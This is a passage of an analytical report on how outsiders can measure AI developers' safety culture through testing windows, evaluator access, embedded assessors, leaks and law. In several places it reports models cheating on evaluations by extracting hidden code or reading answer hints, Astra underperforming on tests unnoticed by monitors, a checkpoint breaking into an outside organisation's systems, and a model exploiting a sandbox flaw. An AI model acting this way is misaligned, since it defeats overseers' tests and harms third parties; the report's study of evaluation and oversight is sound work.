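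Any binding minimum would weaken the prediction about safety compute. If the law required 25%, developers with good and bad safety cultures would probably all report about 25%, and the correlation with their culture scores would shrink even if the scores were accurate. An assessor would have to look at how much safety compute each company used above the minimum, or how much it used before the law passed.

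## How long models are tested before release

Testing time is easier to observe from outside than staffing or compute, because launch dates are public and evaluators sometimes publish when they got access. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. One government institute had three working days to test a Claude model released in February 2026. A short testing period can have innocent causes, so it doesn't necessarily indicate a weak safety culture. The amount of testing done in the same length of time can also vary widely.

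### What happens in a testing window

The testing period starts when testers, many of whom work for the developer, get a near-final checkpoint of the model. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, according to the *System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with those models.

Outside testers include the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). METR, a non-profit, measures how much work models can do on their own. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. SecureBio, another non-profit, tests for abilities that could help someone cause a biological catastrophe. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company also asks individual scientists to try models on problems in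 their fields, and sometimes asks outsiders to review its test methods rather than run tests themselves.

Testers don't always get the version that customers will use. For example, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 but the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. Results from an early checkpoint apply to the released model only if later training made no important changes.

Testers also need to know which safeguards are on. A model that refuses to discuss viruses will score badly on a virology test, however capable it is. Developers therefore give some testers a "helpful-only" version, which answers harmful requests too. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra in several forms, including a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Testing both kinds of version takes longer, but it shows how hard the safeguards are to defeat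 and what someone could do after defeating them.

Early in the testing period, a developer can still retrain the model in response to a finding. In the last few days before launch, it can usually only adjust filters, restrict who gets access or postpone the release. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025 and shared preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7, so METR had about three weeks to find problems and OpenAI had six days to act on the results. An assessor should record both periods, because even a long test leaves the developer little time to act on the results if it ends just before launch.

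### Days, hours and completed tests

Calendar days are the easiest measure of testing, but the hours that testers work and the share of planned tests they complete are just as reasonable. One measure can rise while another falls. Suppose a developer tests two models, one after the other, with everyone working eight hours a day, five days a week.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | 28 | 14 |
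| Working days | 20 | 10 |
| Testers | 10 | 30 |
| **Tester-hours** | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Tests planned | 40 | 100 |
| Tests completed | 36 | 60 |
| **Share of planned tests completed** | 90% | 60% |

The testing window was half as long for the second model, but tester-hours rose by half. Testers completed more tests but a smaller share of those planned, because a more capable model needs more tests. A critic could accurately say that the company halved its testing time and skipped 40 tests, and the company could accurately reply that it did more testing than ever.

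Extra testers can't fully make up for a shorter testing period, because some of the work has to happen in order. A tester notices something odd, designs an experiment to investigate it, and uses the result to decide what to try next. Thirty people with two days each may not have time to reach that last step.

The share of planned tests completed has a different weakness: the developer writes the plan. If the developer had planned only 60 tests for the second model, it would have completed 100% of them without running any more tests. The plan is therefore a useful benchmark only if the developer files it before testing starts.

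A completed test may also fail to produce a reliable result. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure robust.

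OpenAI found a subtler fault in one of its own tests of protein binding. Each question had five candidates and exactly one right answer, but the model wasn't supposed to know how many were right. Some interim checkpoints inferred that there was only one from a variable name in the test environment that included "single_true". OpenAI discovered this by analysing transcripts, which a rushed team could easily skip. An assessor should ask how many tests the testers ran and how many of the completed ones produced results they trust.

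### From six months to a few days

The six-month figure for GPT-4 comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report. One person who worked on the tests said dangerous capabilities were found only after two months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. OpenAI's own documents are roughly consistent with six months, since the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but they don't state how long any one expert had.

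Those two months are a good argument for long testing periods, because a team with one week would have released GPT-4 without knowing about the danger. But the testers in 2022 had never seen such a capable model and had to invent many of their methods. A later team with those methods might have found the same problem in days, so the example is most relevant to models with abilities that no existing test covers.

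In 2024, OpenAI staff complained about the testing of GPT-4o. Windows Central reports that the company sent out invitations to the launch party before its safety team had run its tests. "They planned the launch after-party before knowing if it was safe to launch," one source said. Yet according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, outside testing began in early March, about ten weeks before the launch on May 13.

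Both accounts could be true, because the outside testers worked on snapshots from different stages of training, whereas the staff were complaining about the safety team's tests before launch. GPT-4o had one of the longer testing windows on record if measured from the first snapshot, but it may have had one of the shortest if measured from a near-final version. The party is a separate reason for concern because it suggests that leaders did not expect the test results to affect the launch date. The company could have cancelled the party, but the source's view was that "we basically failed at the process."

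The Financial Times then reported that the cuts had become normal. Eight people familiar with the matter told the paper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate OpenAI's latest models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says some testers had less than a week. The models included o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

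They also complained about the kind of testing. OpenAI had promised to check for misuse by fine-tuning models (training them further on specialised data) to see how dangerous someone could make them. It had done this only with older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A former technical employee also said it was bad practice to test checkpoints that OpenAI later changed.

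OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also pointed out that there was no agreed requirement for fine-tuning tests. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The point about automation is fair for tests that a computer can run and mark. When OpenAI tested Astra in 2026, it simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, which no team of people could have worked through by hand in a few weeks. Automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and faster testing doesn't answer the complaint that OpenAI hadn't run the fine-tuning tests at all.

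METR had more time to test o3 than the Financial Times report would suggest. METR said it had "only three weeks" to evaluate o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. OpenAI reported 15 days in its system card, which matches METR's figure if OpenAI was counting working days. The newspaper's eight sources may have been describing other testers, whose access was shorter. An assessor who asked only METR would have got a very different answer from one who asked only those eight people.

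### Access times since the Financial Times report

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the access times that developers and evaluators have published. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and the author spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The list also leaves out every model without a published figure, and those may have had shorter windows. The table shows most of the entries since late 2024.

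| Model | Release | Tester | Stated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | A week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
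| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The large drop in testing time came between GPT-4 and the models of 2024, with no steady decline in these figures since. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to three weeks in 2025, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models was short throughout and shortest for Opus 4.6. CAISI had one week each for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the trend between those two models depends on the tester.

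Nearly all of these windows are short by the standards that evaluators themselves propose. The EU's code of practice and AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard, both suggest at least 20 working days for much of this work. Only GPT-5's window may have been that long, since METR got access four weeks before release. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concludes in *Evaluation Awareness* that METR, Apollo Research and CAISI lack the time and access they need for rigorous testing.

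One result in the table also fits the prediction poorly. Anthropic received the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, but its outside testers mostly reported having less time than OpenAI's did. That comparison mixes different testers and different kinds of model. METR tested models from both companies in February 2025 and had about a week with each, which suggests that the developers' policies were more alike than the rest of the table implies. The time given to outside testers also excludes most of Anthropic's testing, which the company does itself.

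Fewer figures have been published for later models. METR's summary of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the versions METR received, but not how long it had them. Astra's release slipped by several weeks, so its testers probably had longer than usual. This evidence suggests only that testing times did not keep shrinking at the rate the Financial Times described, and that they have not returned to anything like GPT-4's six months.

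### The government's 30 days

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). By Lawfare's account, 30 days is a maximum, so the order doesn't guarantee officials a month of testing. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating models but decided not to publish it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*. Outsiders therefore can't check what officials test or how long they take.

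GPT-5.6 shows how government limits on access can make pre-launch testing time harder to measure. The blogger Mowshowitz explained in *GPT-5.6* that only users approved by the White House could access the model at first. General release followed on July 9, according to Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*, 13 days after METR published its evaluation. Those 13 days count as pre-launch time only if the testing window closes at general release rather than when the first customers get a model.

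Either way, they aren't evidence of OpenAI's culture, because a company that waits at officials' request may have any attitude to safety. OpenAI wrote that it did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

One government's access can also reduce another's. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two smaller GPT-6 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. If the companies complied, UK AISI may have had no time with the models before launch. A comparison based on its access would then show a sharp drop in testing that neither developer had chosen. Any exclusion was temporary, since *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz,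 2026) lists a section on UK AISI's tests in Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2.

### Innocent reasons for a short window

OpenAI explained its shorter testing window by pointing to automation, which can be checked against records of the tests. If automation is the reason, the developer should be completing at least as large a share of its planned tests as before, and its staff should still have time to read the transcripts. If that share has fallen, automation hasn't made up for the lost days.

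A small update to a tested model also needs less testing time than a new model, because evaluators can reuse their tests and concentrate on what has changed. This may be why METR spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max after spending three on GPT-5. It could also partly explain why UK AISI spent less time on Opus 4.6 than on Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released ten weeks earlier.

Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on January 24 and another on January 26, for a launch on February 5. Apollo, an experienced tester, evidently thought that this update needed new work. It decided that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. To its credit, Anthropic reported this in its own system card, but it released the model without Apollo's assessment.

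Finally, a developer may have done much of its testing before the window opened. Suppose one company tests four checkpoints during training for eight days each, then tests the near-final version for five days. Another waits until training is over and tests for 20 days. The first company's testing window is 5 days, compared with 20 for the second, but the first company tested for 37 days in all and had many more chances to correct the model. An assessor should ask for dated results from the earlier checkpoints, which a developer that tested early will have.

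Testing windows that shrink whenever a rival is about to launch would be much better evidence of a weak culture than a short window alone, because none of these explanations would produce that pattern. The Financial Times's sources alleged this kind of shrinking. An assessor could test for it by comparing releases of similar novelty from the same developer, some made close to a rival's launch and some not. Few developers have published enough dates to allow this yet.

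### Models at work before their release

Even a long period of testing before release may start too late, because developers use new models internally to write code and run experiments, sometimes well before customers get them. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Sam Manning and Alan Chan, a researcher who has written with senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that companies have often not deployed safeguards on these internal models.

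An early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's systems in January 2026, weeks or days before the model's release, so even a perfect test of the final checkpoint would have come after the harm. The break-in happened during testing, so a longer testing period is safer only if the test environment is secure.

In discussing GPT-5, METR said that some of the most serious risks can arise before a company releases a model publicly, so developers would ideally evaluate models before or during training. UK AISI recommends testing at intervals throughout a model's life, including when it overtakes the best previous models during training and after major changes to a released system. Apollo Research wants outside experts to assess training runs as well as finished models. It argues that detecting scheming takes skills that developers don't need for building products, and that one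 outside group could apply those skills at several companies.

Ordinary tests of a finished model can also miss problems. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform on evaluations, could do so without its monitors noticing. METR worries that future models may show fewer obvious faults because training has taught them to avoid detection, and it says a traditional evaluation before release cannot check for this. Running the same tests for another two weeks would not solve that problem, but access to training records might.

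For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it internally, followed by a period of restricted use. In September it announced that outside groups could run assessments during training, but it named no partner and set no terms, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026).

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a legal minimum for this earlier window. A developer would file a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, with an auditor. Nobody could then use that checkpoint internally, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days had passed. The minimum would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Training could continue in the meantime, because a rule that stopped it would encourage developers to save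 fewer checkpoints for testing.

The hash would be useful even without the legal minimum. It would give each testing window a definite starting date and show whether testers had the same version that the company later used. It couldn't settle OpenAI's claim that its checkpoints were "nearly identical" to its final models, because even a tiny change to the weights produces a different hash. But it would show when someone needs to examine the difference.

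A safety culture score should probably correlate more strongly with testing time before internal use than with testing time before release. Customers, journalists and governments watch launches, so a developer has reasons to test before one whatever its leaders think about safety. Almost nobody outside the company sees when staff start using a new checkpoint. Leaders who delay internal use for safety reasons slow their own research and get little public credit.

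### When a finding delays a launch

The length of testing reveals less about a developer's safety culture than whether a finding ever changes the release date. Testing of any length could be a formality, but when a finding might delay a planned launch, the developer has to choose between safety and its schedule.

Astra is the clearest public case of a developer slowing a model over safety concerns. OpenAI announced early test results on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), then slowed the model's development, as its safety rules required. It released Astra on September 3. In the meantime, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it strengthened its safeguards and ran further evaluations, which confirmed that Astra was at the critical level. It also limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model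 delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

The finding was only one cause of the delay. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release was delayed by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the general pause after the Hugging Face break-in and partly because OpenAI took extra time to make the launch safe. OpenAI gave no original launch date, so outsiders can't calculate the total delay or how much of it was due to each cause.

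Other cases are less clear. In 2025 OpenAI postponed its open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download, a week before the planned launch. Sam Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were out, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Delays Open Model Release*. He did not say that a test had found anything. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, and made wider release conditional on better safeguards. The risk affected who got the model rather than when the first users got it. A good measure should count such restrictions as well as delays.

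The number of delays alone would mislead, because a developer that finds no problems has no reason to postpone anything. A better measure is

serious findings that delayed or restricted a launch ÷ all serious findings before launch.

Even on this ratio, a developer that tests poorly can score higher than one that tests well. Suppose two developers release ten models each. One tests thoroughly, makes serious findings about eight models and postpones six of them, so it scores 75%. The other hardly tests, makes a serious finding about one model and postpones it, so it scores 100%. The ratio is informative only when reported with the number of serious findings and the amount of testing.

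Someone also has to decide which findings are serious. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, but another company might have rated it higher. If developers grade their own findings, the one with the strictest standards will classify the most findings as serious and may appear to ignore more of them. The same outside testers should therefore grade every developer's findings.

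A careful developer may also leave time for repairs, such as three weeks between the end of testing and the launch. It can then fix most problems without moving the date, and its record will show no delays. Before testing starts, an assessor should write down the planned launch date and the number of days set aside for repairs. Afterwards, the assessor can count the days spent on each serious finding, whether those days were set aside in advance or added by postponing the launch.

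## How much outsiders can see

An outsider can often learn how many days a testing group had with a new model. It is much harder to learn how many people work on safety at a developer, or how much computing power they use. All of this evidence comes from people and companies with their own reasons to talk or keep quiet, and four questions help to judge it:

- Who produces it?
- What do they gain from a particular answer?
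- Can anyone else check it?
- Does it exist for every developer?

The last question matters because the predictions compare developers, so an exact figure for one company is of little use without figures for the others. The table shows what each kind of source has provided so far.

| Source | Safety headcount share | Safety compute share | Testing window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statements and system cards | Team names and a few totals, without definitions | One week at Anthropic; a pledge and a monitoring cost at OpenAI | Dates or days of access for some models |
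| Securities filings | Total staff at most | Total spending, apparently with no safety share | Nothing useful |
| Anonymous sources | Rough numbers | One team at OpenAI | A few OpenAI launches |
| Sworn testimony | No figures reported | No figures reported | No figures reported |
| Staff profiles and job postings | Rough counts for most developers | Nothing | Nothing |
| Outside evaluators | METR saw staff data at Anthropic but didn't publish them | METR saw training compute at Anthropic, not a safety share | The best source, but only for their own access |
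| Legal disclosure | No figure required | No figure required | No minimum in US state laws; 20 working days suggested in the EU |

### What companies publish

Developers write their own system cards and announcements, and looking careful wins them customers and goodwill. In questionnaire answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), for example, OpenAI wrote that outside testers had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. The institute can't verify such answers, but the testers can contradict them, and METR published its own figure for how long it had access to o3. Nobody outside a developer can contradict its claims about staff or compute in this way, which is the main reason testing time is the best documented of the three quantities.

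OpenAI said in November 2025 that its testers sign non-disclosure agreements and that it reviews and approves what they publish. The contract excerpts it released treat the agreement's own terms as confidential, so a tester might need OpenAI's permission to disclose how much time its contract allowed. OpenAI also offers to pay testers regardless of what they find, and some decline.

Even when a developer publishes its testing dates, outsiders can overestimate how much testing took place before launch. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers worked on the model from early March to late June 2024. But OpenAI released the model on May 13, so about six weeks of that period came after the launch. Counting the whole period would give about 16 weeks of outside testing before release instead of ten.

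Securities filings are more trustworthy than blog posts, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. But companies write them to inform investors about the business, and Anthropic's prospectus apparently treats its compute as one pool, with no figure for safety. Filings also cover Google DeepMind and xAI poorly, because they belong to Alphabet and SpaceX, whose filings describe much larger businesses.

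Staff profiles and job postings cover the most developers, since nearly every developer recruits in public, and anyone can repeat a count. But employees write their own profiles and may label the same job safety or engineering, depending on which looks better to the next employer. A count also needs a definition of safety work, and Olson's estimate for four developers did not include one.

### Leaks and testimony

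Anonymous sources have supplied much of what the public knows about OpenAI's resources, including the Superalignment team's compute and the shortened pre-launch tests in 2025. Reporters guard against made-up claims by finding several people who agree, as Fortune did with half a dozen. Readers still can't tell whether those people reached their views separately or heard the same story from one colleague.

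Court testimony comes from named witnesses who face cross-examination and risk prosecution if they lie. In Musk v. Altman, which went to trial in a federal court in Oakland in spring 2026, Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its founding mission as a non-profit. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, report that Helen Toner, a former board member, said the board fired Altman in 2023 because of a pattern of behaviour related to his honesty, candour and resistance to board oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman disputed this account and told the court that he was honest and trustworthy.

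A chief executive who resists oversight would be a bad sign for safety culture, so the testimony is relevant to the score. Outsiders learn much less from it about safety staffing, safety compute and pre-launch testing time, because lawyers ask about what their case needs, and this case was mostly about money and control. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Musk's lawyers used cross-examination to attack Altman's credibility and brought up OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he had a stake. A lawsuit over a specific promise, such as the 2023 compute pledge, might have been more useful, because each side would have had to hand over relevant documents, including compute budgets.

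Courts also only examine companies that somebody sues. Musk owns a rival developer, and no comparable trial has put xAI's safety staff under oath.

### Why the gaps are not random

The information outsiders have about AI developers is skewed, so an assessor can't just collect it and accept a larger margin of error. Contented employees rarely contact reporters, and reporters follow some companies much more closely than others. OpenAI makes the best-known chatbot and has many former staff with grievances. Journalists may never report a similar complaint from staff at a less famous developer.

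Differences in press coverage can badly distort a comparison between developers. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that in one year a famous developer refuses eight of its safety team's requests for compute and a quiet developer refuses sixteen. Each refusal has a 25% chance of reaching the press at the famous developer and a 5% chance at the quiet one. On average, the public will hear of two refusals at the famous developer and 0.8 at the quiet one, although the quiet one refused twice as many. If the leaks are independent, there is a 44% chance that the public will hear of no refusals at the quiet developer.

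Openness likewise puts a developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week, and critics can object that this is too low. A developer that publishes no figure avoids that criticism, even if its real share is 1%.

Leaks can also affect the culture score, because the Future of Life Institute's experts rely partly on third-party accounts. If the same news stories lower a developer's grade and provide the evidence that it gives its safety team too few resources, the score and the correlate will agree even if the stories are unrepresentative.

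If a developer doesn't disclose information, an assessor should treat that information as missing data, not as evidence that the developer has no problems. The assessor could at least send every developer the same questions and publish the names of those that refuse to answer.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

What outsiders learn also depends on what employees feel safe telling them. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently.

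OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three dismissed safety researchers, including a number of clear violations of its policies for handling information (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It also said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no more specific reasons (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

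Korbak gave a different account on X, writing that OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking to The Information about a new and supposedly harder-to-monitor model design, and wrote that the story had undermined their work. On METR, they wrote that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models possible to monitor, and they said he removed sensitive details before sharing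 documents.

Wang's case involved her access to an executive's email inbox, which she had for recruiting. According to the letter, she had asked the IT department to remove that access, but it failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to protect information about its models, and employers often keep the details of a dismissal private, so OpenAI's silence proves little. The researchers are defending their reputations, and they may not know everything the company found. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, one of the bodies the researchers wrote to, could compare the messages Korbak sent to METR with the rules in force that day.

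The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. Korbak and colleagues wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Staff who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. They may also give more guarded answers to a culture survey if they doubt it is anonymous. A developer's culture score could then rise just after its staff became more frightened, and the leaks that might have contradicted it could stop.

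The letter also expressed fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR and named it the following month as one of four groups serving as embedded assessors. Whether OpenAI gave those groups enough access is a separate dispute.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer under agreed terms of access and publication. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for using them partly on grounds closely related to safety culture: for many risks, a company's rules, safeguards and habits matter as much as the model does. Testing a finished model from outside reveals little about them.

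In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in such evaluators, and on September 12 Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". Apollo Research welcomed the pledges in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. The same month, OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these include time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw, but there is no comparable reason to delay publishing a headcount.

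On November 16 OpenAI named its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will have six people there for four months. They will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. The two have provisionally agreed on a further assessment of the monitors.
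- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the partners credible and is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it. But he thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

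Transluce set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee receives an unredacted version.

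Apollo Research has similar rights. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an employee told Apollo that the safety team had lost half its chips and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

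Critics object mainly to how little the assessors can see. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Worried employees are unlikely to contact the team under that rule.

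OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Ahmad and Von Arx could both be right, because an assessor can have deep access to a model but very little access to the company that makes it. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's.

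Apollo Research said OpenAI had already narrowed one pilot by early December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), and Nightingale researchers thought the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

None of the four briefs appears to cover staffing, the division of compute or release schedules. METR may learn something about the resources that monitoring takes from the records of one training run, and Apollo may hear about deadlines from the researchers it meets. Under the terms, Transluce could still request the figures and report publicly if OpenAI refused.

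### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has already seen some data of this kind at another developer. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data that included training compute and headcount. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

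METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The project didn't try to measure how much of Anthropic's staff or compute went to safety, but it shows that a developer can give a small outside team sensitive data on staff and chips. If the staff data listed people by team, METR could have calculated the share working on safety with little extra work.

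METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made its conclusions public, but it opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this information could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

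Anthropic's reason for the redactions applies less strongly to a safety share, because a percentage alone doesn't reveal a total. But rivals who know that a developer has 100 safety researchers could work out from an exact share of 5% that it has 2,000 researchers in all. Publishing a range of 4% to 6% would only let them narrow the total to between about 1,700 and 2,500, and would still distinguish the developer from one at 10%.

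METR's access also revealed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

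The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to the line. A developer could do the same with any of the three quantities, for example by reporting "over 5%" for a safety share of 5.01%. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

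An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill may soften its criticism in order to be invited back. METR's record at Anthropic is some evidence against this. In May, METR (2026) published its view that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected to the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a survey on model use. The same faults could also spoil a survey of safety culture. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR its longest look yet at the company's research. But if an evaluator had toned down a report to keep its access, the public would be unlikely to find out.

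Outside access also covers only some developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR had access to internal models and non-public information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first *Frontier Risk Report*. That is four developers, compared with the nine that the Future of Life Institute grades. Developers also choose whether to let evaluators in, so those with the most to hide are the most likely to be missing.

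### What the law requires

A law could solve the coverage problem by making every large developer report the same figures. No law passed so far does this.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which they used outside evaluators. The law sets no minimum for safety staff, safety compute or testing time. Its closest provision to risk culture requires developers to describe the internal governance that ensures they follow the framework. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This makes any figures a developer volunteers about managing that risk a little more credible, but it might also lead cautious lawyers to advise against volunteering any.

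SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators or journalists, so an employee in Korbak's position couldn't rely on it to protect conversations with METR.

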